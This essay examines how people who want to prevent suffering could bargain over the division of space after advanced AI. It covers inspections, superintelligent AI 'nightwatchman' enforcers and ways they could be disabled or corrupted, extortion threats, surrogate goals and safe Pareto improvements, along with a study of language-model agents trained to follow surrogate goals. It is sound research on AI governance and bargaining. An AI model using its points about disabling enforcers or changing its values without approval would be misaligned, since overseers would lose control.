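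The hard part is stopping people from dropping out. In the example with 100 owners, each owner has a net gain of 8% if everyone complies. An owner who refuses while the other 99 comply gains 9.9% and gives up nothing. The others cannot exclude this free rider from the benefit, whereas a harbour could recover some of the cost of a lighthouse by charging the ships that docked there.

Forethought was at first optimistic that voluntary contracts could solve the problem, but found this surprisingly difficult. A contract that took effect only if all 100 owners signed would prevent free-riding, but any owner who didn't care about suffering could hold out for an enormous payment. People might even use advanced technology to change their own values so that they no longer wanted the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Social pressure probably works only in communities of hundreds or thousands.

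Governments have historically funded large-scale public goods by forcing people to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can collect taxes, and warns against futures in which individuals have total control over their own resources. A bare division would be such a future, because once the owners have secure regions and no common government, nobody can make them contribute. It should be easier to commit them to contributing beforehand, while each still needs the others' consent to get a region.

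The scheme can work even if some owners are completely indifferent to suffering. If 60 of the 100 owners care and 40 don't, a rule covering every region gives each of the 60 a net gain of 8% and each of the 40 a loss of 2%. Together, the 60 gain the equivalent of 4.8 regions and the 40 lose the equivalent of 0.8, so the owners who care could easily compensate the rest. Reducers who own land could also use it to compensate the indifferent owners and leave those who care to bear their own losses.

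Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, which would need no enforcement. On some theories of rational choice, people should treat their own decisions as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will decide. An owner who decides to comply then has reason to expect more compliance from others. With 99 other owners, complying is worthwhile if it raises the owner's estimate of each one's chance of complying by about 19 percentage points. With 1,900 others, one percentage point is enough. But many people reject these theories, so the reducers should not count on this kind of cooperation.

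Even a perfectly enforced agreement would fail for some kinds of preferences. The model assumes that people spend more on a cause when each dollar achieves more, but Forethought notes that people who learn that some charities are much more effective than others rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. If every owner always spends 1% of output on preventing suffering, each covers half of the 2% clean-up, and fifty units of suffering remain with or without an agreement.

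Dividing power widely can also leave less for shared causes. Suppose each owner spends the equivalent of 90% of one region's output on their own wants and gives away the rest. A single owner of 100 regions would give 99.1 regions' worth of output to shared causes, while 100 owners with one region each would give only ten in total.

The owners also might not fund what the reducers want. In one of Forethought's examples, a nationalist would rather join a billion compatriots in funding something that benefits their nation than join ten billion people in funding something that each of them values a hundredth as much. Owners might similarly band together to protect minds like their own and ignore suffering subroutines.

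### Small gains for the builders, large gains for the reducers

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little from trade between parties with linear values. They think the best hope would be a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that satisfies both sides. People who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might, for example, create a society that is both blissful and wise. But similar values can make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can fully worship both gods at once. Forethought adds that even in the most optimistic case, trade between two parties with a galaxy each can at most double the value each gets.

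The builders' gains are modest. If meeting the reducers' demands lowers output by 2%, the builders can get at most 98 regions' worth of output instead of 90. But a party's maximum gain depends on its starting share. A party that starts with half can at most double it, while one that starts with a tenth can get up to ten times as much. The reducers reach that tenfold limit in the example, since they prevent all 100 units of suffering instead of 10.

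People who want to prevent suffering can bargain well because they only need suffering to be absent. A region without suffering is already a hybrid good, since its builders can fill it with almost anything else they like. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about digital minds. Even if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, a minority who do care could bargain for large improvements, provided these require little enough sacrifice from everyone else.

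Suffering-focused people who also value happiness would give up land they could use to create it. Suppose one of them would fill each region with 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and sees no value in the kind of lives the builders create. If meeting the demands reduces the value the builders get from their land by 2%, the deal takes away 1,840 units of happiness and prevents 90 units of suffering. This person should accept it if they consider a unit of suffering more than about 20 times as important as a unit of happiness. If the reduction is 25%, each region handed over prevents only three units of suffering, and the ratio would have to be above 333.

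## Check whether distant regions can be held to the terms

If the reducers hand over land in return for painless methods, the builders get the land at once, while the reducers get only a promise about what will happen inside other people's computers for billions of years. That promise may be hard to check, because a painful algorithm may give off the same waste heat as a painless one. A promise to respect borders is much easier to check. In a 2026 video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin points out that an invasion fleet would have to brake as it arrived, and that its exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

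Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) illustrates the problem by imagining a trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From space, computers running hedonium probably look much like computers running copies of Earl, so Earl can't tell whether Andy is running the copies. Any news of a breach would reach Earl about two million years late, and he would have been producing hedonium for Andy all that time.

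### How long messages take

Tomasik imagines a federation covering the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies about 110 million light-years across that includes our own. Each galaxy transmits digital copies of its representatives to a congress at the centre. From the most distant galaxies this takes 55 million years, and the decisions take another 55 million years to travel back. If the galaxies stayed in contact for 10¹² years, they would have time for at most about 10,000 exchanges, and probably fewer because the distances grow as space expands. But according to a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, the Local Group, which contains the Milky Way and Andromeda, will lose contact with everything else in 100 to 150 billion years. That would allow only about 900 to 1,400 exchanges.

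Within the Milky Way, an exchange would take about 100,000 years. The galaxy has 100 to 400 billion stars, so Tomasik thinks compromise would still be very important even if galaxies never traded with one another.

But 100,000 years is a long time for a government to wait for an answer. According to a footnote in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took to sail from England to Australia. A message to even the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. Haqq-Misra's *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) examines how physics and existing law would limit a state's authority over missions to other stars. The Outer Space Treaty restricts territorial expansion by states but requires them to oversee private organisations. At such distances, the overseers would have to travel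 with the mission.

### Whether outsiders could intervene

Wiblin's video discusses the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of whether attackers or defenders would win a war between neighbouring galaxies. Lasers would arrive without warning, but an attacker in Andromeda would be aiming at where targets in the Milky Way had been 2.5 million years earlier. Lasers could destroy planets, but not billions of small habitats moving on random orbits. Millidge compares attacking such a civilisation to "trying to punch holes in a fog". Fast projectiles could steer towards their targets, but at 90% of the speed of light they would give the defenders up to 250,000 years of warning, and a small push would make them miss.

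Invasion ships would be at the greatest disadvantage. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), explains that they have to carry their own braking fuel because nobody at the destination will help them slow down. If a ship needs nine tonnes of this fuel for each tonne that arrives, its owners have to accelerate ten tonnes to deliver one.

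This conclusion depends on well-prepared defenders who control the energy of a whole galaxy, and on nobody finding a way to travel faster than light. It is also less certain for neighbouring stars. If two stars are ten light-years apart, a projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light arrives only about 13 months after the light from its launch.

If defenders have the advantage, a division with no conditions attached should be stable, because nobody gains by attacking. But the reducers couldn't force anyone to keep conditions, since a fleet sent to rescue suffering minds would face the same difficulties as any other invasion. Wiblin suggests that a civilisation that wants another to stop doing something could probably get this by negotiating, with far fewer resources. To negotiate, the reducers would still need something to offer after the regions are settled.

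### Separate regions with inspectors

The simplest design gives each party its own regions and lets the others send inspectors. Tomasik points out that the owners could destroy the inspectors, and nobody would be close enough to stop them. The congress could require owners to prove that they had left the inspectors alone, but it might have no way to verify the proof. If the inspectors fell silent, the reducers would know something was wrong, so a dishonest owner would do better to replace them with forgeries that kept sending good reports.

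Inspections would achieve more if the builders had something to lose. Suppose the reducers keep their ten regions and run some of them painlessly in whatever way the builders like, as long as the reducers find no breach. The reducers have no other use for these regions, so they have no reason to break their promise and lose nothing if they have to stop.

If painless methods reduce output by 2%, builders who comply get 88.2 regions' worth of output from their own 90 regions. Each region the reducers run for them adds another 0.98 regions' worth.

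| Regions run for the builders | Builders' output if they comply | If they cheat and nobody finds out | If they cheat and the reducers stop | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.16 | 91.96 | 90 | 92% |
| 5 | 93.1 | 94.9 | 90 | 37% |
| 10 | 98 | 99.8 | 90 | 18% |

Offering all ten regions makes even poor inspections useful. If the reducers had given the regions away, they could not take them back, and the builders would gain by cheating even if they were caught.

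The table leaves out how long news takes to arrive. Suppose the reducers would discover every breach, but only after 2.5 million years. Builders who cheated would then be ahead for about the first 31 million years if the reducers were running two regions for them, and for about the first three million if the reducers were running ten. Owners who plan for billions of years would comply in either case, so delay is a smaller problem than concealment, at least with patient owners.

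### Every region settled by a mix of parties

Tomasik thinks it might work better for each galaxy to have the same balance of factions, so that the factions could keep one another in check. In the worked example, the reducers would have 10% of the influence in each of the 100 regions instead of full control of ten. They could inspect computers in person and settle most disputes locally, without waiting for news from another galaxy.

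The other 90% might turn on the reducers. Tomasik worries that conflicts in some galaxies could end with one party eliminating another, and doubts that the rest of the supercluster could verify this or do anything about it. A minority living among its rivals would lack the protection that distance gives separate galaxies. Wiblin says that attackers would ideally want self-replicating machines already established inside the enemy's galaxy. In a mixed settlement, every party would start in that position. This gives the reducers some power to enforce the conditions, but it also makes a surprise attack much easier. If the reducers lost, their messages to other regions would stop, unless the winners forged them.

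Suppose the reducers can prevent all the suffering wherever they survive, and none wherever their rivals eliminate them. Under a territorial division, the builders break their promise in half of their 90 regions, which leaves 45 units of suffering. Mixed settlement is better if the reducers lose in fewer than 45 of the 100 regions. But if each defeat involves a war that causes another five units of suffering, mixed settlement is better only if they lose in seven regions or fewer.

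So reducers who add up suffering should prefer mixed settlement to a division whose conditions nobody can check, provided a 10% minority can defend itself. They could improve their chances of doing so by keeping control of something the majority needs, such as part of the power supply. Someone whose duty is only to prevent cruelty where they are in charge would probably prefer a territorial division, because mixed settlement would mean giving up ten regions they could keep free of suffering and sharing responsibility for 100 regions where they couldn't prevent it all.

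### Rules built into every probe

Tomasik expects the universe will be easiest to divide before the first self-replicating probes leave. Instead of taking separate regions, the parties could agree on one package of compromises and send it everywhere. This would prevent anyone from cheating by settling more than their share.

In a more detailed proposal from Forethought, every probe leaving the solar system carries a superintelligent AI "nightwatchman" that stays more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It monitors heavy industry and the creation of new AI systems, checks how people use their computers, and lets no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. Its code protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering.

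The reducers would want more than this. The builders' one unit of suffering per region might not count as astronomical, and Forethought wants the enforcers to leave people alone unless they threaten harm on a galactic scale. But it also suggests that people in different star systems could ask the enforcers to monitor voluntary contracts. An exchange of land for painless methods could be one such contract. The enforcer would be on site with access to the computers, so the reducers wouldn't need to rely on the owner's reports.

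JordanStone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that small risks add up across many independent star systems, so somebody would almost inevitably cause a galaxy-destroying disaster unless very effective governance reached nearly everywhere. Forethought therefore wants enforcers so reliable that the expected number of failures in the whole future is far below one. People who want to prevent suffering could accept much lower reliability, because an enforcer that fails in one region out of 100 still prevents 99% of the suffering.

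This difference could lead to disagreements about design. If the enforcers are identical, a single bug could disable every one of them. Forethought suggests building several designs, but notes that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of a flaw that lets all the suffering through.

| Design of the enforcers | Expected suffering in 100 regions | Chance that all regions fail | Chance that at least one region fails |
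|---|---|---|---|
| One design everywhere | 5 units | 5% | 5% |
| Ten independent designs, ten regions each | 5 units | Almost zero | 40% |

People who fear that one reckless colony could destroy the universe should choose a single design. Reducers who simply add up suffering would be indifferent between one design and ten. Those who think the badness of suffering rises with the square of its quantity would strongly prefer ten designs, which reduce the expected badness from 500 to about 73.

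Using enforcers with several different designs would also make some mistakes easier to notice. If the enforcers' definition of suffering leaves out some kind of mind, they will report perfect compliance while those minds suffer. Identical enforcers would all make the same mistake, but enforcers with different designs might disagree about a case, which researchers could then investigate.

Forethought suggests limiting surveillance by having the enforcers switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted out of contact, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. It acknowledges that this would not prevent suffering, and it thinks the vast majority of lives might be lived in that late period. The reducers should therefore insist that the enforcers stay on.

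### Whether AI could make contracts unbreakable

An enforcer like this works only if no party can corrupt it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a mostly hopeful account of how the United States and China might bind themselves to share future resources. Each could let an AI system control important decisions and enforce the agreement, even against the country that built the system. The system might punish a breach by damaging its own side. In a deal about suffering, the penalty should not hurt anyone, so the system could cut off power to the offending computers instead.

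The other side would still need to check that the system works as its builder claims. The two countries could avoid relying on each other's systems by building an independent enforcer together. Nobody has created a world police force like this, partly because any group that captured it would gain enormous power. Forethought thinks jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

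If so, the reducers could examine one enforcer on Earth before anyone copied it, which would be much easier than inspecting every computer in a distant galaxy. But they would be relying on that examination for billions of years. Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchmen if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only their narrow code.

finm (2026), in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, summarised the paper on a discussion forum. One commenter, OscarD, preferred a single superintelligence built by both countries, in which each side's values have some influence, to a universe divided into two camps. OscarD thought that two camps might fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race, and that one agent could make moral trades more easily than two. The reducers would then have no separate settlements for the majority to attack. They would have to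 make sure from the start that the system gave their values the agreed weight, because they would have no independent power to correct it later.

### Values that change over billions of years

Tomasik doubts that any compromise made at the start could last forever, because complex digital agents would have to keep the same goals while they learn and change for billions of years. Galaxies that do not communicate would probably develop different beliefs and values, and might eventually come into conflict.

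Even a very small chance that each region abandons the conditions could undo an agreement over time. If that chance is 0.1% per million years, about 63 of the 100 regions will have done so after a billion years. To keep 90 regions compliant for that long, the chance would have to be about 0.01% per million years.

Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties could keep the enforcers reliable. This is more plausible than keeping a whole civilisation's values fixed, because an enforcer has a much narrower task. The inhabitants could still change their religion or politics. But a proof can only show that software follows its specification. If the specification describes suffering in terms of the computers that existed when the parties signed, engineers a million years later may build something that can suffer but that the specification does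 not cover, perhaps without meaning to.

The enforcers could receive updates, for example after a vote to ban some newly discovered harm. But an update could take tens of millions of years to reach distant regions, and as the universe expands, some regions would stop receiving messages. Updates are also risky, because somebody could use them to remove protections. The reducers could ask for a rule that an update from far away may add a kind of mind to the protected list but not remove one. Each enforcer should also be able to investigate new kinds of mind itself, so it doesn't have to wait for researchers in another galaxy.

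### Early or late agreement

The reducers have good reasons to settle the terms before expansion begins. Until then, everyone is within reach, inspectors can examine the probes, and the builders may need the reducers' consent. Forethought warns against sending enforcers after the first probes, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower them.

Uncertainty about who will win can also make the builders more generous. In Forethought's example, whichever country wins control of the future gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets one. Each country values resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With even chances, each would accept 100 units for certain instead of gambling. By the same formula, builders with a 90% chance of winning would accept about 40% of everything, but at 99% they would insist on about 91%. Builders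 with these values could therefore accept conditions that greatly reduce their share early on, but would have little reason to accept them later. Builders with linear values would gain nothing from settling early, because they don't mind the gamble.

The argument against setting terms early is that people may commit themselves to something foolish. A Forethought paper suggests several precautions, such as limiting early deals to who owns what and leaving out how owners will use their resources. That limit would be dangerous for the reducers, because the builders would get secure titles immediately and would no longer need anything from the reducers when the two sides negotiated conditions later. The same paper also suggests restricting how owners use their resources, to prevent what other people see as major wrongs. The reducers should make that restriction part of the original deal.

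Even so, an early list of protected minds will probably be incomplete, because nobody yet knows which systems can suffer. Suppose the parties sign when scientists recognise only the systems that account for 54 of the builders' 90 units of suffering. If the list can never change, the other 36 units will continue for as long as the regions last.

Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in a reply to finm that the parties could agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. A principle such as "prevent severe suffering in any mind" would cover kinds of mind nobody had thought of. It would also give a lot of power to whoever interprets it, so the reducers should help choose the interpreters and keep a fixed list as a minimum.

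Clauses that let somebody cancel a badly designed deal would help less. Forethought suggests asking a future AI model to judge whether the parties had made a serious mistake, given what they could have known at the time. But failing to protect a mind that nobody suspected was suffering might not count as a mistake. Cancelling the deal after settlement would also free the builders from its conditions without removing them from their regions.

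Temporary agreements have worked before. Forethought gives the example of Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network, which started under interim agreements that helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements began five years later. But a party that has become stronger in the meantime can demand better terms, and both sides may race to gain power before the temporary agreement expires.

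Making expansion temporary would therefore be safer than making the protections temporary. In a comment on *A nightwatchman on every probe*, one reader proposed increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong before taking the next step. After the first two steps, people could take about seven more without leaving the solar system. If each step required the reducers' consent, they could add newly recognised minds to the protected list while inspections were still quick and a breach could still delay the next step.

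A more cautious approach would be to agree only to wait. Michael Dickens, another commenter on finm's post, wanted the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement that they could do it safely. They would not need to decide what it should do until then. Forethought suggests a similar delay for space, in which new laws could forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. The reducers could support this without knowing which minds can suffer or deciding yet whether to hold out for more bargaining power. But the delay would have to apply to everyone, because a single group that left early could settle distant regions without any conditions.

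## Protect the agreement against threats to cause suffering

An owner with no wish to cause suffering might still threaten to do so, because the reducers would give up a lot to prevent it. Distance protects most people from such threats, since an enemy would have to invade their region to damage what they care about. But the reducers care about suffering everywhere, so any owner can carry out a threat against them within its own region.

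How vulnerable suffering-focused people are to threats depends on their view. Someone who thinks their only duty is to cause no suffering themselves can refuse to give in and hold the owner responsible for what follows. But someone who thinks no amount of happiness can compensate for one tortured life is very easy to threaten, because the threat needs only a single victim.

### How one threat could undo a good agreement

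In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. If he complies, he loses resources he could have used to help animals. If he refuses and she carries out her threat, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

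Suppose that a region devoted entirely to suffering produces 1,000 units of it instead of the usual 1. An agreement under which owners run every region painlessly prevents 90 units compared with a bare division. A 9% chance that one owner carries out a threat to create such a region adds 90 expected units, which cancels the benefit.

Giving in would also be harmful, because if the reducers surrender their ten regions without getting conditions in return, the builders run all 100 regions and total suffering rises from 90 units to 100. Reducers who have already traded their land for conditions requiring painless methods could still face a demand to release everyone from them.

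| What the owner demands | Suffering if nobody makes a threat | If the reducers give in | If they refuse and the owner acts | Chance of action at which giving in and refusing are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reducers' ten regions, under a bare division | 90 | 100 | 1,089 | 1% |
| An end to all conditions, under a good agreement | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the first case, reducers who consider only the immediate choice should give in if they think there is more than about a 1% chance that the owner will carry out the threat. That makes them an attractive target. In the second case, they would lose more by giving in, so they can take a harder line. If reducers enforce the conditions by keeping some regions as a reward for builders who comply, those regions also give others something to extort.

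### Which moral views lose most

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely a mostly great future is if executed threats use up a small but meaningful share of all resources. Their answer depends on whether a moral view limits how good the future can be, and whether it adds up good and bad things together or separately. If a view has such a limit and adds them up separately, then once the good things reach the limit, creating more of them cannot make up for anything bad.

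| Limit on how good the future can be? | Treatment of bad things | Mostly great future? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | In one total with good things, without much extra weight | Likely |
| Yes | In one total with good things, with heavy weight | Unlikely |
| Yes | Added up separately, with a limit at least as large | Unlikely, and worth zero at most |
| Yes | Added up separately, with no limit or a much larger one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
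| No | Without much extra weight | Uncertain |
| No | With heavy weight | Unlikely |

The fifth row is uncertain because people with unlimited ambitions may not get enough resources, even without threats. Strict negative utilitarians are closest to the fourth row, because the best future they can imagine scores zero and every threat carried out lowers the score.

Suppose threats that are carried out use 1% of all resources and do as much harm as another 1% could do good. Someone who weighs good and harm equally would score the future at 99 − 1 = 98, while someone who gives harm 100 times as much weight would score it at 99 − 100 = −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices, though they say they have not studied the subject closely. There is little public writing on it, partly because learning about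 threats can make people more likely to use them.

Cooperation between owners could increase the danger. Forethought notes in its 2026 article on moral public goods that a group that can pool resources for something all its members like may also be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. A hundred owners who each mildly dislike suffering may not be worth threatening one by one, but a single threat could extract a payment from all of them. Forethought doubts that such a group would end up worse off overall by its own standards. But it thinks coordination might be bad for people who care mainly about avoiding bad outcomes, because they bear the risk of threats and get less of the benefit.

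### Threats and honest requests for payment

Reducers who want to resist extortion still need to pay owners for using painless methods, so they must be able to tell these payments from extortion. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that, unless the target gives something up, the threatener will do something harmful that they would otherwise have no interest in doing.

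Suppose a builder asks for a fiftieth of a region in return for switching to painless methods. If the builder was going to use painful methods anyway, this is an honest request, and declining it leaves the reducers no worse off. An owner who promises to create 1,000 units of suffering unless the reducers meet a demand is making a threat, because the owner would have no reason to create it if the reducers didn't care.

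The distinction therefore needs a baseline. Bob compares the world with one without Alice, but this comparison would also count against the honest builder, whose region contains a unit of suffering that an empty region would not. A better baseline is what the owner would do if the reducers had nothing to offer.

Under this baseline, an owner who enjoys cruelty can offer to stop in return for land, and the offer counts as a trade rather than a threat because the owner would cause the suffering anyway. That is an uncomfortable result. The baseline also faces Ord's problem of counterfactual trust, because an owner might adopt a painful method only to collect a payment for abandoning it.

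The parties could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a baseline in advance. For example, they could record 1 unit of suffering for every region the builders run, and allow payments only for reductions below that level. An owner who raised the suffering to 5 units and offered to return to 1 would get nothing, and individual owners would have no reason to exaggerate their plans. But a common baseline would be unfair to some owners, and it would need revising whenever researchers discovered a new kind of suffering.

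Once the parties have signed a ban, obeying it becomes the baseline, so an owner who demands extra payment to comply is making a threat, even if they would sincerely prefer to break the ban.

### Refusing every threat

If the reducers never gave in and everyone knew it, an owner would gain nothing by threatening them. This could hold even if they occasionally gave in. Suppose an owner demands ten regions and always carries out the threat if refused, losing the use of one region. The owner gains on average only if the reducers give in more than one time in 11.

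But if refusing fails to deter even one threat, the result could be very bad. Suppose that, under a bare division, the reducers would certainly face one threat if people expected them to give in. Refusing is then better than giving in only if it lowers the chance that a threat is carried out to below about 1%.

Some owners might not believe that the reducers would refuse, and others might commit themselves before finding out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may make the commitment and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Similarly, the reducers could bind themselves to refuse at the same time as an owner commits to carrying out a threat.

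Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, adds that a policy of refusing makes potential threateners worse off, so they may punish anyone who adopts it, to deter others from doing the same. They would aim the punishment at what the target really cares about, which here is suffering. Baumann thinks a firm commitment to refuse might still be valuable.

A policy of refusing to give in to threats could also prevent useful trades. If reducers mistakenly treated every request for something in return as a threat, they would lose the chance to make 90 regions painless.

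### A shared ban with enforcement

The builders might support a ban on threats because they could be threatened too, for example by a rival who threatens to wreck regions they want to use. But wrecking a region deprives the builders of only that region's output, while filling it with suffering adds about ten times as much suffering as the builders' 90 regions normally contain. Builders who expect to make more threats than they receive might prefer no ban. Forethought doubts that all parties would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would be stable.

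It would be easier to ban the harmful act than the threat, because under a ban on threats a tribunal would have to decide what a region's owner would have done otherwise. If the agreement sets a maximum amount of suffering for each region, an owner who exceeds it is in breach whatever their motive.

Enforcement would also weaken threats. Suppose an enforcer on site stops 99% of attempts to devote a region to suffering. The expected harm from a threat of 1,000 units falls to about 10, roughly what the reducers would lose by surrendering their ten regions under a bare division. They could reasonably refuse, and an owner who expected to be stopped would have little reason to threaten them. This protection would fail if an owner disabled the enforcer first or a group had settled beyond its reach.

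### Surrogate goals

A different approach is to accept that threats will occur and make them less harmful when somebody carries them out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post.

In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, because she really hates the idea. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

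The reducers could appoint an AI negotiator that counts a region full of such spheres as just as bad as a region full of suffering. An owner who carried out a threat against this surrogate goal would lose the use of a region, as before, but nobody would suffer there. Suppose that, under a bare division, the negotiator surrenders all ten regions in response to nine threats out of ten, and that the owner always carries out the threat when refused. With ordinary threats, the expected total is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,089, or about 199 units. With the surrogate goal, it is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 89, or about 99 units. The surrogate goal removes most of the harm from threats, but the total is still about 9 units higher than if nobody had made a threat, because the reducers lose their land as often as before.

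Baumann suggests as an extension that people could choose a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by their original values. Strict negative utilitarians should find such a goal easily, since they would prefer almost any lifeless region to one run by the builders.

Several conditions have to hold before threats shift to the new goal:

- **The new goal must not distort other decisions.** The negotiator shouldn't spend land on preventing harmless spheres. Baumann suggests a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat, but the negotiator would then have to recognise threats reliably.
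- **Owners must believe in it.** Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people usually infer someone's values from their behaviour. The reducers have visibly tried to prevent suffering everywhere, while nobody has seen them make any sacrifice to prevent platinum spheres. Letting owners inspect the negotiator's design might solve this.
- **It must be about equally attractive to threaten.** If making spheres is much harder than causing suffering, owners will go back to threatening suffering. If it is much easier, the reducers will face more extortion.

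Owners may also know things that the reducers don't about what a threat would require of them. Baumann thinks the simplest solution is to make the surrogate goal somewhat easier to threaten, so that most owners prefer it despite these differences. The reducers would then lose more land to extortion, but the risk of extreme suffering would fall. A strict negative utilitarian should usually accept this, because an executed threat adds about 100 times as much suffering as surrendering all ten regions.

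Surrogate goals would be harder to use if there were many suffering-focused groups, each with a different one. A threat to cause suffering would put pressure on all of them at once, while a threat to make platinum spheres would affect only the group whose surrogate goal is to prevent them. Baumann therefore wants groups with similar original goals to adopt similar surrogate goals. But a group might prefer an unusual surrogate goal, hoping that fewer people would threaten it.

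Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally serious threat to burn money, and checked whether the agents gave in equally often to both. Simply explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step method that detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds only to the translation. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks. These results are encouraging, but the agents could only give in or refuse, and the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model. The study also did not test whether a hostile owner would believe the surrogate goal was real.

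### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in bargaining that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies the parties were going to use. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies the idea formally for people who send representatives to play a game on their behalf. These people can agree to change their representatives' instructions without having to predict who would have won.

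*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If each player expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise that gives them less than victory. But they can still agree to replace every score v with 0.5v + 2.5.

| Outcome | Original scores | New scores |
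|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The new game gives the players the same reasons to dare or swerve, so they should play it the same way. Whatever happens, no player does worse than before, and at least one does better. The players can achieve these scores by playing a symbolic version first and binding themselves to act on the result. For example, player 2 has a third option, conceding, which gives player 1 a score of 8 and player 2 a score of 0. Nobody would normally concede, because swerving is always better. But if only player 1 dares in the symbolic version, player 2 can concede in the real game and receive 3 of player 1's 8 points, which gives the scores of 5 and 3.

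Both sides also lose when an owner carries out a threat against the reducers, so a similar improvement should be possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if players can also make contracts with outsiders based on the game's result, such improvements exist in nearly all games where one side's gain doesn't always equal the other's loss.

DiGiovanni describes another example, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would but settle any breakdown with a simulated war. The reducers would have to make sure that the simulated soldiers couldn't suffer.

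The parties could also plan to renegotiate after a failed bargain, an approach developed in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). In DiGiovanni's illustration, one party demands 50% of the influence over a future AI's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both keep their demands, but they agree in advance that if the demands conflict, they will fight for control without the device. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each would choose to join such a scheme, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. For the reducers under a bare division, a threat would then add at most 10 units of suffering instead of 999.

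The assumptions may not hold. Parties may demand more if they know a breakdown will be less harmful, much as insured drivers may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore thinks parties will join only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. This may require each side to verify what the other would have demanded without the scheme. The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and that could recreate the original conflict.

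All these methods measure improvement against what would otherwise have happened, including any threats. An owner who was going to extort the reducers could still do so after adopting one of these methods. They would help most against the rare disasters in which neither side backs down.

Early commitments may rule out better arrangements later. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably discover and use safe Pareto improvements themselves, but considers the risk of such mistakes large enough to justify more research. In mid-2026, CLR reported that a shortage of people was holding this work back.

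The reducers could combine several of these defences, but the order matters. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before announcing a policy of refusing threats, so that anyone who punishes the policy targets the surrogate goal. The reducers should therefore give their negotiator its surrogate goal before making any other commitments, and ask for the cap on suffering in each region while the builders still need their consent.

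## Accept, hold out or refuse

Suppose the builders make a final offer after long negotiations. The reducers would hand over all ten of their regions. In return, the builders would ban extreme suffering everywhere and run 37 or 38 regions with no suffering. The remaining regions would still contain 25 units of ordinary misery. If the talks fail, both sides will fight for everything, and the expected result is 90 units of suffering.

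A strict negative utilitarian should accept, because 25 is less than 90. They should even accept an offer that left 89 units if they were sure they couldn't get a better one. People with other suffering-focused views may judge the same offer differently, especially if they think space would otherwise stay empty.

| What the person cares about | If the alternative is a fight | If the alternative is empty space |
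|---|---|---|
| Minimising all suffering | Accept | Refuse |
| Preventing extreme suffering first, then everything else | Accept | Accept if the lives are good otherwise |
| Happiness too, with a weight of 2,000 on suffering | Accept | Accept |
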